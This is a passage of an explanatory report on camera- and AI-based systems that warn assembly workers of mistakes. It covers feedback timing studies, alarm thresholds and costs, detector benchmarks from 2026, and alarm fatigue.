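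Within the predictive conditions, there was no significant difference between sound and picture. Participants completed 28 of 40 trials perfectly with sound and 24 with the picture, a gap that could easily be chance. Most people liked the combination of the two best. On timing, 12 preferred predictive feedback, seven preferred reactive feedback and one wanted none. One participant called the predictive sound "sometimes too aggressive".

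The main comparison, 65% with 15%, needs some care because a wrong block on the stack made the trial a failure even if the participant removed it immediately. Reactive feedback comes only after a wrong placement, so it could not turn a failed trial into a success, and its success rate was bound to be close to the rate without feedback. The count of sequence errors probably has the same bias. Reactive trials averaged 2.06 errors and 2.3 cues, which suggests that a wrong block still counted as an error after the participant had removed it.

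A factory would want to know whether the finished stack was right, but the published results don't include that. Multiplying correct blocks per minute by trial length gives a rough estimate of four correct blocks out of seven without feedback, six with reactive feedback and just under seven with predictive feedback. On that estimate, reactive feedback improved the finished stack about 70% as much as predictive feedback did.

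Predictive feedback didn't save time either. Its trials took 46.9 seconds, about as long as those with reactive feedback, because pulling a wrong Duplo block off a stack is quick. That was 13.8 seconds (42%) longer than trials without feedback. The researchers saw people become more cautious and sometimes pause when the system warned them. People without feedback were quicker partly because nothing prompted them to fix their mistakes. By the same rough estimate, the extra 13.8 seconds yielded nearly three more correct blocks, or about five seconds per block. The extra time is worthwhile if a wrong block would ruin the product, but not if an inspector could swap it in two seconds.

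The task also tested memory more than assembly skill. Few people can memorise seven colour names in one second. Someone who had forgotten the order could pick up any block, move it towards the stack and learn the right colour from the warning. The study didn't measure whether anyone did this. A worker at a bench with the instructions on a screen makes fewer memory mistakes, so a warning helps less.

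### Tangrams: checking whether a piece still has room

When workers choose their own assembly order, a system can't treat a part as wrong just because it predicted a different one. TanCRAFT, the later system for tangram puzzles, solves this problem by counting.

The seven tangram pieces are two large triangles, one medium triangle, two small triangles, a square and a parallelogram. Mokhtar and colleagues divided each target figure into two sections, such as an animal's head and body, and listed how many pieces of each type belong in each. Suppose the head takes the medium triangle, the square and one small triangle. Either small triangle can go to the head at any time, but once one is there, moving the other there becomes a mistake.

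To apply this rule, the software has to locate every piece and predict where the moving one is going. It outlines each piece in the camera image and estimates its position and angle. The hand tends to cover a piece when its path would be most informative, so a filter estimates the piece's position by assuming a steady speed until it is visible again. One network then assigns each piece to the head, the body or neither. Another predicts the moving piece's next nine positions from its last nine, again about one second ahead. A third estimates which section the piece will join. The system warns if that section has no room for the piece and the estimated probability is at least 0.55.

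Under the counting rule, one misread piece can cause a false alarm about another. If the software wrongly assigns a small triangle to the head, it will raise a false alarm when the participant brings the right one. The network that assigns pieces to sections was correct for 95.8% of pieces in a test. If its errors were independent, which they probably aren't, it would assign all six of the other pieces correctly only about 77% of the time. The rule also misses some mistakes, because a piece in the right section but the wrong place passes the check.

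TanCRAFT processes about 9.7 frames a second, or one every 0.10 seconds. Its nine-frame forecast covers 0.93 seconds, which leaves 0.53 to 0.63 seconds after processing and human response, a little less than in the block task. If a warning only just met the offline test's limit of 0.44 seconds, subtracting the 0.27 seconds that Ray Chaudhuri's volunteers needed would leave 0.17 seconds for the hand to come to rest.

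### What the tangram trial found

Twenty new participants built a fox, a swan, a camel and a penguin, each with a different kind of feedback and a four-minute limit. The researchers balanced both the order and the pairing of figures with feedback. After each figure, participants rated how demanding the task felt on the NASA Task Load Index questionnaire. The continuous tone in the table is the one described earlier, which grew louder as the risk of a mistake increased.

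| Feedback | Mistakes | Warnings | Workload | Success | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.90 | 0 | 3.63 | 45% | 193.8 |
| Reactive | 1.95 | 1.20 | 3.20 | 50% | 172.9 |
| Predictive | 0.90 | 2.75 | 3.05 | 70% | 148.5 |
| Continuous tone | 0.75 | 1.85 | 3.32 | 70% | 170.1 |

Compared with no feedback, predictive feedback led to significantly fewer mistakes, lower workload, more successes and faster completion. It did not save time in the block trial, but it did here, probably because a piece in the wrong section can make the whole puzzle go wrong.

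The evidence against reactive feedback is weaker. The paper reports only one significant difference between the two, in mistakes, with a p-value of 0.036. That value comes from a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the direction the researchers expected. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, above the usual limit of 0.05. The comparison also used a weak reactive system, which gave 1.20 cues per figure while people made 1.95 mistakes. Even if every cue was correct, nearly four in ten mistakes went without one.

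People made the fewest mistakes with the continuous tone, but they found it more demanding than the single warning and took about 22 seconds longer. Perhaps people have to keep listening to a tone that keeps changing. The researchers treated this condition as an extra comparison, so the small difference in mistakes means little.

Predictive feedback reduced mistakes by 4.0 per figure with only 2.75 warnings, so participants must have avoided some mistakes without a warning. At the 45% precision of the offline test, about 1.5 of those warnings would also have been false. One early mistake may lead to others, so preventing it may prevent several. Participants may also have become more careful after the first warning. A panel on the monitor showed them which section each piece belonged to, and a warning may have reminded them to look at it. If so, a cheaper reminder might achieve part of the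 effect, which would be worth testing before buying a forecasting system.

Nobody can directly count the false alarms in the predictive sessions. When a warning sounds and the piece then goes to the right place, the warning may have prevented a mistake or interrupted someone who was about to place the piece correctly. Mokhtar's group therefore left out the predictive and continuous sessions when they measured how well the software anticipates mistakes. A plant will have the same difficulty, because its log won't show which of the heeded warnings were needed. To find out, it has to run the software silently for a while and see what workers do without warnings.

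Both trials took place in a quiet room with light toy pieces, no tools, no danger and no production target. Each person took part in only one session, so the results can't show how people would respond after hundreds of warnings. Mistakes were also far more common than a factory would tolerate. The trials are good evidence that people can change course on a one-second forecast, but only weakly indicate how much a production line would gain.

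### Why touching the wrong part isn't a mistake

A system that warned at first touch would have more time, but both Bonn systems ignore touching. The reason comes largely from research on the video game Tetris, in which players turn and shift falling shapes to fill rows. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) noticed that players made many moves that brought a shape no closer to its final place. They called these *epistemic actions*, which are physical actions meant mainly to make thinking easier, faster or more reliable, as opposed to *pragmatic actions*, which bring the person closer to the physical goal.

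Players could turn a shape on the screen in as little as 0.1 seconds. From a pilot study with three players, Kirsh and Maglio estimated that turning it mentally takes 0.8 to 1.2 seconds, so turning it on the screen is quicker. Players also sometimes moved a shape to the side wall and back before dropping it, apparently to count the columns. They did this in only about 1% of drops, mostly from high up, where the column is harder to judge by eye.

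Kirsh and Maglio's example from assembly is sorting nuts and bolts before starting. A worker at the cylinder might hold both covers side by side, or try a cover against the tube to see whether the ports line up. Turning a cover by hand takes longer than pressing a key, so the saving is smaller than in Tetris, but the principle is the same. In overhead video, these actions can look very much like the start of a mistake.

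Researchers disagree about whether skilled people do this more. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, analysed 173 games by 59 Tetris players, from beginners to tournament winners. By their loosest definitions, complementary actions became more common as weak players improved, then rarer among better players. The strongest players hardly used them. If assembly is similar, an early warning would disturb learners most, but learners also make the most mistakes and most need the warnings.

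Destefano's group also point out that a move made to gain information is hard to distinguish from a change of plan. A player who shifts a shape to the wall and back may be counting columns or may have changed their mind. The distinction hardly matters for an assistance system. A worker who picks up the rear cover, notices the mistake and puts it back has corrected it without help, so a warning when they touched the cover would have been unnecessary.

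An early trigger causes more false alarms when people often handle parts that they aren't about to fit. People seem to have done this rarely in the block task. Mokhtar's group compared their forecast with a simple rule that the next block placed will be the one just touched. The published rates are consistent with a test of 122 placements in which the touch rule made 100 predictions and got four wrong, while the forecast made 107 and got one wrong. So for a fixed sequence of parts in separate bins, a reach into the wrong bin may be nearly as good a signal as a forecast, and far easier to detect.

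The figures would be different at a bench where people sort and compare parts. Suppose that in 1,000 steps a worker fits a wrong part 10 times, and on another 50 occasions picks up a part out of turn to move it or look at it. An alarm triggered by touch, even with a perfect camera, would sound 60 times, and 50 of those alarms would be false. A better camera wouldn't help, because the system counts touching a part out of turn as a mistake. The alarms would also give the worker a reason to stop handling parts and perhaps compare them mentally instead, which would be slower and might be less accurate.

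Touching a part can damage it, for example when a bare finger meets a lens or a worker without an earthing strap picks up a sensitive circuit board. In these steps, the system should treat the touch as the mistake and warn as the worker reaches for the part. In most other steps, it is better to count a mistake only from the point of commitment.

### Choosing for each step

One bench can use all three kinds of timing. The entries below are judgements for an imagined bench, like those in the earlier table of phases.

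| Mistake | When to give the cue | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong cover on the tube | Once it is on the tube, before the tie rods | The check is reliable and lifting the cover off is easy |
| Wrong small part in a snap fit | Before it lands | One push of 0.38 seconds commits the worker |
| Wrong part onto glue | Before contact, ideally during the reach | Nobody can undo it |
| Wrong heavy housing | When it rests on the fixture, before clamping | A warning during the carry could make the worker drop it |
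| Forgotten final tightening | When the worker starts the next step | Until then, the worker may still be about to do it |

The Bonn approach is less suited to heavy parts such as the housing. Both systems warn while the hand is carrying something, because that is when the forecast becomes useful. This is harmless with a Duplo block, but the earlier table allows interruptions while a worker carries a heavy part "only to prevent injury", so the system would have to hold the warning that the forecast made possible.

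A plant can often gain more time to warn a worker by rearranging the bench than by forecasting further ahead. If each cover has its own bin, the camera can detect a reach into the wrong one before the hand grasps anything. At the standard pace, this adds as much as 0.46 seconds to the 0.81 seconds that remain after the hand arrives.

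## Setting the threshold for an alarm

Detection software usually produces a score, such as 0.62, for how likely it is that something is going wrong, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold that somebody has set. A lower threshold catches more mistakes but gives more false alarms. The right threshold depends on how rare the mistake is at a given bench and how much harm a needless interruption does compared with a spoiled part, which is information the software does not have.

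### Why rare mistakes make most alarms false

The earlier calculation for the tangram software of Mokhtar and colleagues gave only about one correct alarm in thirty for a worker who misplaces one part in a hundred. It works for any detector. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of correct steps that set off a false alarm, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

For the tangram software, *r* is 0.77 and *f* is 90 out of 402, or 0.22. The table applies the formula to 10,000 placements.

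| Base rate | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% (the test) | 1,486 | 1,807 | 45% |
| 5% | 385 | 2,127 | 15% |
| 1% | 77 | 2,216 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 2,237 | 0.3% |

The number of hits falls from row to row, but the number of false alarms changes little, because most placements in every row are correct and any correct placement can trigger a false alarm.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. An alarm from this software multiplies the odds of a mistake by *r*/*f*, which is about 3.4. At a base rate of 1%, the odds are 1 to 99 before the alarm and 3.4 to 99 after it. For half the alarms to be right, *r*/*f* would have to be 99. With the same recall, the software could then give false alarms on only 0.8% of correct placements, about 1/29 of the current rate.

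Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) pointed out in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that car collisions are so rare that most alarms will be false, even with a sensitive detector that rarely sounds when there is no danger.

Better software can reduce false alarms while catching almost as many mistakes. Mokhtar's group ran five other programs on the same 498 placements, and none had a precision above 28%. One was their earlier block-stacking system, adapted to tangrams by giving it fixed regions of the picture for each section of the figure. It caught 79% of the mistakes, slightly more than the new system, but raised roughly 230 false alarms, compared with 90 for the new system. Much of the improvement probably came from working out which section each piece belongs to as the figure grows.

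The group set the new system's threshold at 0.55, which gave the highest *F1*, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall. F1 is convenient for comparing programs, but it doesn't reflect how serious each mistake is, so it is a poor guide for an assembly bench where one wrong part can be easily removed and another has to be scrapped.

### When a warning is worth the interruption

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule for such decisions: work out the expected cost of each option and take the cheapest. For a warning, four quantities matter:

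- *p* is the chance that a mistake is under way.
- *C* is the cost of a false interruption.
- *V* is the loss that a heeded warning prevents.
- *h* is the chance that the worker heeds the warning.

If the system warns, there is a chance of 1 − *p* that nothing was wrong and the worker loses *C*. There is a chance of *p* × *h* that the warning is right and the worker acts on it, which saves *V*. Silence costs and saves nothing by comparison. A warning is therefore worthwhile when *phV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

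*p* > *C* / (*C* + *hV*)

Suppose a worker loses 5 seconds to a false alarm while looking up, checking the part and finding their place again, and saves 95 seconds of rework by following a correct warning. (These and the section's other figures for time lost or saved are invented.) If workers follow nine in ten warnings, the system should warn whenever the chance of a mistake is above 5.5%. If they follow three in ten, the threshold rises to 15%, because each warning is less likely to prevent rework.

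The 15% may be too high, because a worker who ignores most alarms also loses less time to the false ones. If *C* fell in proportion to *h*, the threshold would stay at 5.5%. But a tone distracts people even when they don't act on it, so the right threshold is probably between 5.5% and 15%.

*h* also depends on the threshold itself. In the usual model for weather warnings, a forecaster compares the cost of taking precautions with the loss from bad weather. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) added that the share of people who comply depends on the threshold, because a low threshold produces more false alarms. The designer of an assembly alarm should therefore use the *h* expected after months of alarms, which may be much lower than in the first week.

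At a base rate of 1%, with the 5 and 95 seconds and an *h* of 0.9, the tangram software would have 77 hits and 2,216 false alarms over 10,000 placements. The hits would save about 110 minutes and the false alarms would waste about 185 minutes. By the rule, the plant would do better to switch the software off or raise the threshold. At the 19% base rate of the test, the software would save about 14 times as much time as it wasted with the same threshold.

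*V* differs from step to step, so the threshold should too. The table keeps *C* at 5 seconds and *h* at 0.9.

| If the worker fits the wrong part | Loss prevented | Warn when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Loose cover, lifts straight off | 3 s | 65% |
| Snap fit, to be prised apart | 40 s | 12% |
| Bolted part, to be undone and refitted | 95 s | 5.5% |
| Glued part, scrapped | 900 s | 0.6% |

The loss should include only what this particular warning prevents. If a camera will check the cover before the tie rods go on, an earlier warning saves only the few seconds it takes to lift the cover off, even if a finished cylinder with the wrong cover would be expensive. That is why waiting is better in the first row and forecasting is better in the last.

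In the last row, the threshold for a warning is 0.6%. If one glued part in a hundred is wrong, the chance of a mistake is above that threshold before the camera provides any evidence, so the rule recommends a warning every time. Workers would stop heeding such an alarm. A base rate above the threshold suggests that the step needs something other than an alarm, such as a bin that opens only for the right part, or a check before the glue comes out.

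### A score is not a probability

The rule needs a real probability, which detectors rarely provide. The tangram system's threshold of 0.55 applies only to its prediction of where a piece is heading, and does not include the chance that the software has misread the pieces already placed. In the test, 45% of the alarms were right, though all of them scored at least 0.55.

*Calibration* converts a detector's score into an estimated probability that a step is a mistake. The designer collects recordings, groups the steps by score and counts the mistakes in each group. If 4% of the steps that scored around 0.6 were mistakes, a score of 0.6 means a 4% chance of a mistake. The result must be tested on different recordings. *Evidence of Absence* (2026), on a system that uses sound to warn of hazards hidden from a vehicle's cameras, follows this procedure. In each of five rounds, it fits the scale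 on four-fifths of the recordings and tests it on the rest.

A scale also has to match the place where the system will work. Laboratories deliberately make mistakes common, because otherwise they would have to record for weeks to see any. Suppose software trained on recordings in which 20% of steps were mistakes gives a step a 50% chance of being a mistake. On a line where 1% of steps are mistakes, the same evidence implies a chance of about 4%, assuming that mistakes look the same in both places. To correct the figure, the designer divides the software's odds (1 to 1) by the old base-rate odds (1 to 4) and multiplies the result by the new ones (1 to 99).

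### How the chances add up over many checks

A system checks a step more than once. In *Speak When You See It*, Chen (2026) tested an AI model on cooking videos from head-worn cameras. Every five seconds, the model had to decide whether the current step was complete and, if not, whether something had gone wrong. One version gave a false alarm at 18% of the checks during correct steps, and a better-trained version at 7%.

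If *f* is the chance of a false alarm at each check and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A 40-second step has eight checks, so the chance of disturbing a correct step is about 80% if *f* is 18%, and 44% if *f* is 7%. To disturb no more than one correct step in twenty, the software would have to raise a false alarm at no more than 0.6% of checks.

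Chen measured the share of correct steps that actually had a false alarm, and it was lower, at 41% for the first version and 27% for the second. Many steps end before the eighth check, and the checks aren't independent. If a hand hides a part or the light makes a steel washer look like brass, the software will probably misread the scene in the same way five seconds later. When the same model had no training on the task, 83% of the steps with a false alarm had one at the first check.

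This clustering leaves some steps without false alarms, but eight checks at 18% still produce an average of 1.4 per step. With a slightly different setting, Chen counted 1.3 to 1.5 false alarms per correct step for the first version. Although 52% of those steps had none, workers on the others hear the same false alarm repeatedly.

Software that analyses every frame makes so many checks that even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. At 15 frames a second, it checks 432,000 frames in an eight-hour shift, so an error in one frame out of 10,000 could mean 43 false alarms. The sound-based system in *Evidence of Absence* was set to allow false alarms in 1%, 2% or 5% of time windows, which came to 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour. These hourly figures are rough because the hazard-free recordings lasted only about six minutes, and the figure of 58 is extrapolated from six alarms.

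### How good detectors are in 2026

*PROVIA* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most useful published test for a plant, because it measures how many mistakes the software catches at a number of false alarms fixed in advance.

PROVIA analyzes video from a head-worn camera. It learns the possible orders of steps from error-free recordings. During the work, it keeps one record of what the person has done, including mistakes, and another of how far the job has correctly advanced. After a wrong step, the software can therefore check the next one against what the person did rather than against the plan.

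When a step ends, PROVIA divides the odds that it was a mistake by the odds estimated beforehand to get an evidence score. If the estimated chance of a mistake rises from 10% to 25%, the odds go from 1:9 to 1:3 and the score is 3. The software then adds 1 to its running total and multiplies the result by the score. Starting from zero, one such step brings the total to 3 and a second brings it to 12. If the second step had instead looked right, with a score of 0.5, the total would have fallen to 2. The alarm sounds when the total reaches the threshold, so two mildly suspicious steps in a row can trigger an alarm that neither would have triggered alone. The total then returns to zero.

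Wen and colleagues chose the thresholds on one set of recordings and tested them on another. They also tested three *controls*, rules that don't use the video. These base their alarms on the step number, the time elapsed, or how often a step at that position had gone wrong in training. The table gives the share of mistakes that PROVIA caught, with the best control's share in brackets.

| Recordings | Mistakes in the test | 0.1 false alarms a minute | 0.5 a minute | 1 a minute |
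|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking (CaptainCook4D) | 442 of 1,391 steps | 15% (10%) | 60% (53%) | 84% (83%) |
| Mixed manual tasks (HoloAssist) | 931 of 17,705 steps | 3% (2%) | 12% (6%) | 21% (14%) |
| Assembly (IndustReal) | 17 of 194 steps | 10% (29%) | 39% (59%) | 67% (88%) |

A rate of 0.1 false alarms a minute amounts to 48 in eight hours of correct work. At that rate, PROVIA missed 85% of the cooking mistakes and 97% of those in the mixed tasks. If an assembly line had 20 mistakes per shift and the cooking figures held there, the system would catch three of them, and three of its 51 alarms would be correct. At 0.5 false alarms a minute, it would catch 12 mistakes and raise 240 false alarms.

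On the assembly recordings, no method beat all three controls at any of the three rates. The test had only 17 mistakes, so each one changes the detection rate by about six percentage points. At the strictest setting, PROVIA caught fewer than two mistakes on average, while the rule based on elapsed time caught five. Wen's group had only four mistakes from which to choose the thresholds, and the strictest threshold produced 0.126 false alarms a minute, or about 60 a shift instead of 48. The test is very weak evidence of how well PROVIA would work on a production line, and there is no larger assembly test at a fixed false-alarm rate to compare it with.

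The angle-grinder recordings have more mistakes, 177 in the test, but Wen and colleagues didn't use them for the alarm test. Given a random wrong step and a random correct step from these recordings, PROVIA scored the wrong one higher only 57% of the time, when chance is 50%. The steps in these recordings last one or two seconds, and the two hands work on different things at once.

PROVIA's alarms also come after a mistake has ended. At 0.5 false alarms a minute, the typical delay was 9.3 seconds in cooking and half a second in the mixed tasks. Most alarms came before the next step ended, so they could still save a bolted part but would be too late for a glued one.

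The tangram software looks far better, with 77% of mistakes caught before they happened. But it raised 90 false alarms in about 122 minutes of recordings, or 0.74 a minute, which would be about 350 in a shift. It also worked with seven known pieces on a clear table under a fixed camera. When Mokhtar's group retrained it without one of the figures and tested it on that figure, its F1 fell from 0.57 to 0.51. They haven't tested it with new parts or in a new workspace, which would be harder.

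Most testing for general assistance is still on cooking. The detector in *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (November 2026) compares each action with the written instructions, which would suit a factory well, but its test recordings are of five cooking tasks.

### A timer that beat the published detectors

Controls matter because software can raise its score on some tests by predicting roughly when mistakes happen. Wen's group found an extreme case in an older test for detectors, which cut every recording at its first mistake and checked whether the software labelled the last action as wrong. A rule that produced two events at fixed times, and called the second a mistake, got a perfect score without using the video. The best published detector they compared it with had scored 0.54 on one set of recordings and 0.47 on the other.

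Chen found a similar weakness in Ego-MC-Bench, a current test in which a human coach corrected people as they worked. Chen's timer raised an alarm 25 seconds into every step and declared the step complete at 30 seconds. Its F1 for mistakes was 0.373, compared with 0.27 for the best published result. Chen had picked the two delays to suit the test, but delays picked on other recordings still gave 0.361.

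The timer does well because an alarm counts as correct if it comes within 15 seconds of a marked mistake, whatever its message. The windows around the marked events cover 29% of the running time, so an alarm at an arbitrary moment has a fair chance of falling in one. The timer is useless as an assistant, since it confirmed none of the correct steps in time. Chen therefore compared programs on both scores together and worked out the best combinations that rules using no video could reach. None of the 18 published results on Ego-MC-Bench was better than these.

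Chen then asked a small, untrained video model whether a mistake had occurred. Its average probability of "yes" was 0.798 when there was a mistake and 0.795 when there wasn't. On black frames, its probability of "yes" for correct steps fell to 0.146. The model seems to have responded to the sight of a person working.

To make the model use the video, Chen trained it on pairs of moments from the same recording, each the same number of seconds into its step. In one moment the step was finished or had gone wrong, and in the other neither had happened. The kitchen and the cook were also the same, so the model had to tell the moments apart by what the cook had done. Chen calls this *evidence-contrastive training*. It used 209 videos and took about 15 hours on one graphics processor.

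Adding the pairs to otherwise identical training cut false alarms from 18% of checks to 7%. On Ego-MC-Bench, which the model had not trained on, it confirmed 59% of correct steps in time, compared with 30% for a published version of the same model trained on far more data. It stayed silent when shown a blank screen, while the version trained without the pairs gave 109 false alarms. In 931 test pairs matched for time, it picked out the finished step in 90% to 92% of pairs and the mistaken step in 75% to 77%.

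It is still a weak detector of mistakes. On Ego-MC-Bench it caught 18% of the mistakes, and 43% of its alarms were right. Its F1 for mistakes was 0.246, lower than both the timer's and the 0.337 of the version without the pairs, which raised more than twice as many alarms. Chen also read 25 of its correctly timed alarms on the other cooking test. Nine named the actual mistake, three named it in part, and 13 named a different one. A worker who hears "wrong amount" after fitting a part backwards will look in the wrong place, so a buyer should ask separately how often the message names the right mistake.

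On a line with a fixed cycle time, a timer may compare even better with a camera than it did in the kitchen. A supplier should be able to show that its camera outperforms a timer.

### Models that speak too often or too little

Another problem is that many general AI models that watch video and talk to the user have no threshold to adjust. *GuideMe* tested 13 systems on cooking, handling objects, daily tasks and fitness. At each chosen moment, a system had to give guidance or write only "Silent". A little over half of the moments called for guidance. The table shows how often some of the systems spoke, whether or not they said the right thing.

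| Model | Spoke when guidance was due | Spoke when silence was right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33% | 18% |
| MMDuet2 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

A useful assistant would have a high number in the first column and a low one in the second. GPT-5.2 spoke equally often whether or not the user needed help. Chen compared the 13 systems with rules that used only the time since the last remark. At the same rate of false alarms, the rules responded to more of the moments that needed guidance than 12 of the systems did. The remaining system spoke every time.

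Qwen3.8-Max, a newer model, wasn't much better in Chen's cooking test. Without special training for the task, it raised a false alarm on 53% of the correct steps.

Such tests also make talkative models look better than they would in real use, because speaking is the right choice far more often in them. In the 700 validation videos released for the contest behind *Ambient @ EgoProactive 2026* (2026), the assistant should speak at 54.3% of the decision points, whereas a worker at a bench might make one mistake in a hundred steps. *GuideMe* includes a version on 100 videos that is closer to real use, with a decision every second and silence nearly always right. On this version, GPT-5.2 spoke wrongly at 46% of all moments, or about 28 times a minute. Doubao-Seed-1.8 hardly spoke, and its overall score rose from 38.6 to 90.3 out of 100. When mistakes are rare, a system that does nothing scores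 very high on accuracy, so accuracy is not a sound basis for buying one.

A designer using such a model should first make sure that it provides a number to which a threshold can be applied. *Ambient @ EgoProactive 2026* separates the decision to speak from the wording. The software reads the model's probability for a single answer, "speak" or "silent", compares it with an adjustable threshold, and only then produces a sentence. This scored much better than letting the model write freely, and a plant can change the threshold without retraining the model.

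### Setting a false-alarm budget

A *false-alarm budget* is the maximum number of false alarms per minute or per shift that a plant allows a system. Workers can judge a budget more easily than a percentage, because most people could say whether ten false alarms a shift is tolerable but few could say whether a precision of 0.45 is.

Once the limit on false alarms is set, the designer runs the software on recordings of ordinary work and picks the lowest threshold that stays within the limit. If recall at that threshold is too low to be useful, allowing more false alarms won't make the system useful for long, and the plant should look for a better detector or a different check.

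The cost rule gives an upper limit for the budget. If a false alarm takes 5 seconds, rework takes 95 and *h* is 0.9, one hit saves as much time as 17 false alarms waste. A system that catches 10 of the 20 mistakes in a shift therefore saves time overall with up to 171 false alarms. But at that level 94% of alarms would be false, and *h* would be unlikely to stay at 0.9. With a budget of 10 false alarms, half the alarms would be right. In a shift of 2,000 steps, that allows a false alarm on about one correct step in 200, a far lower rate than the tangram software achieved.

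When several steps share one budget, the plant can raise *C* in the cost rule for every step at once until the total fits, which is better than dividing the budget equally. This first removes the warnings that were barely worth giving. Doubling *C* to 10 seconds raises the threshold for the bolted part from 5.5% to 10.5% and for the loose cover from 65% to 79%.

### A separate threshold for dangers

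Warnings of danger need their own threshold because *V* is much larger. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) applies the same expected-cost reasoning to cars and suggests, as an example, treating an unnoticed collision as 10 times worse than a false alarm. The system should then warn when the chance of a collision is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. A ratio of 10 is far too low for comparing a crushed finger with a two-second robot stop. With a ratio of 10,000, the threshold would be about 0.01%.

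No plant can verify a camera system's estimate of 0.01%, because that would take records of a huge number of near misses. This is a good reason for a safety function to measure how close the hand is and how fast the robot is moving, and to stop the robot whenever the distance is too short, instead of estimating the chance of a mistake. Stopping the robot also works whether or not the worker reacts, so *h* hardly matters.

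Needless stops are still worth counting, since they delay people and tempt them to defeat the safeguard. But they shouldn't count toward the same limit as quality warnings. Otherwise, many wrong-part alarms in one day could use up the limit and prevent the system from warning about a hand near the robot.

### Waiting for confirmation

The tangram system warns as soon as a single frame reaches the threshold, so one bad frame is enough for a false alarm. A simple improvement is to require several frames in a row. If each frame had an independent 10% chance of a false reading, three in a row would all be false only 0.1% of the time. The real gain is smaller because a hand that hides a part in one frame usually hides it in the next two. Requiring several frames therefore filters out brief misreadings but not persistent ones. Checking again works better if the view has changed, for instance because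 the hand has opened or a second camera provides a side view.

Waiting also leaves less time before the part lands. At the tangram system's 9.7 frames a second, two extra frames take 0.21 seconds out of a margin of 0.53 to 0.63 seconds. That delay may be acceptable with a slow beginner but too long with a practised worker making a snap fit. An alarm for a loose cover can be delayed several seconds for confirmation without harm.

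*Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) provides some evidence that delaying an alarm can lower the average cost per case in software that warns about business cases likely to end badly. The trade-off is similar at an assembly bench, but the deadline there may be half a second away.

### Pausing after an alarm

After an alarm, the system should stay quiet about the same problem for a while. The worker needs time to react, and until then the wrong part is still in view and would keep triggering the alarm. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, a model that decided directly when to speak repeated itself in over 60% of its remarks. When a separate stage weighed the evidence first, the system spoke about 11 times less often. A larger share of its remarks were appropriate, but it gave fewer correct remarks at the right time.

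The system should not mute all alarms for a fixed time after each one, because mistakes tend to come in groups. In Assembly101, a large collection of assembly recordings, 73% of the 707 mistakes followed an earlier one in the same recording. A system that muted all alarms for a minute could fail to report the next mistake while the worker was still correcting the first. It should therefore mute only repeat alarms for the same mistake on the same part, until the worker moves the part or starts another step.

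PROVIA resets its running total to zero after each alarm, so it needs new evidence before the next one, but it keeps its record of what the person has done. A bench system could do the same. If the worker leaves the wrong part in place, a steady light can stay on without a second tone, and the system can speak again just before the point of commitment, when the worker is about to fit the tie rods.

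## What repeated false alarms do to people's response

The cost rule for alarms includes the chance that a worker heeds a warning, which changes with experience. A worker who has checked after forty alarms and found the right cover in their hand each time will probably respond differently to the forty-first. *Alarm fatigue* usually means a slower, weaker or absent response after long exposure to many alarms. The term covers several separate processes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

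### Four reasons for not responding

The best known is learned distrust, or the "cry wolf" effect, in which people find that the alarms are usually wrong and begin to discount them. It doesn't take many alarms. For *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 collision alerts from a system covering West African airspace and judged 313 of them false. The alerts came about once a day, so their number can hardly have worn anyone out, but a controller had every reason to disbelieve the next one. (The experts counted false alerts and did not measure how controllers responded.)

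People who can't tell a true alarm from a false one may also act on alarms about as often as they expect them to be true. If they expected three alarms in four to be true, they would act on about three in four.

Frequent alarms dull workers' perception even if every alarm is correct, because a sound that recurs all day attracts less and less attention. Silencing is deliberate, as when a worker who is behind schedule turns down the volume to get on with the job. That worker may still think the alarms are useful.

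In interviews for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025), 27 nurses in China described how they and their colleagues responded to alarms. Some ignored alarms they judged unimportant, and one colleague seemed not to notice a device sounding in front of him. Others switched off blood-pressure monitoring so that its alarm couldn't sound. New nurses had different problems, such as missing an alarm beside them or stopping their work for every alarm. So a trainee who doesn't respond may be overloaded rather than tired of alarms.

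The table suggests how to tell the four apart at a bench. The last two columns are judgements, not test results.

| Process | Main cause | What an observer might see | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned distrust | Low precision | The worker hears the alarm and carries on, or checks the part first | Fewer false alarms |
| Matching | Low precision and no way to check | The worker obeys some alarms and ignores others just like them | A way to check each alarm |
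| Dulled perception | Many alarms, true or false | The worker doesn't look up and can't recall the alarm later | Fewer alarms of every kind |
| Silencing | Workload | A muted speaker or a covered camera | Less effort per alarm, or more time |

### Distrust and matching in the laboratory

The standard work on the cry-wolf effect is psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. In his experiments, people who expected something unpleasant that was then cancelled were less afraid when a similar threat followed. False alarms seem to weaken public warnings too. According to the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), hazard warnings with a high share of false alarms become less effective over time at getting people to act in advance.

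Wrong-part alarms don't usually frighten people, so experiments on behaviour are more relevant to assembly. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton interrupted 138 students during a demanding task with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none.

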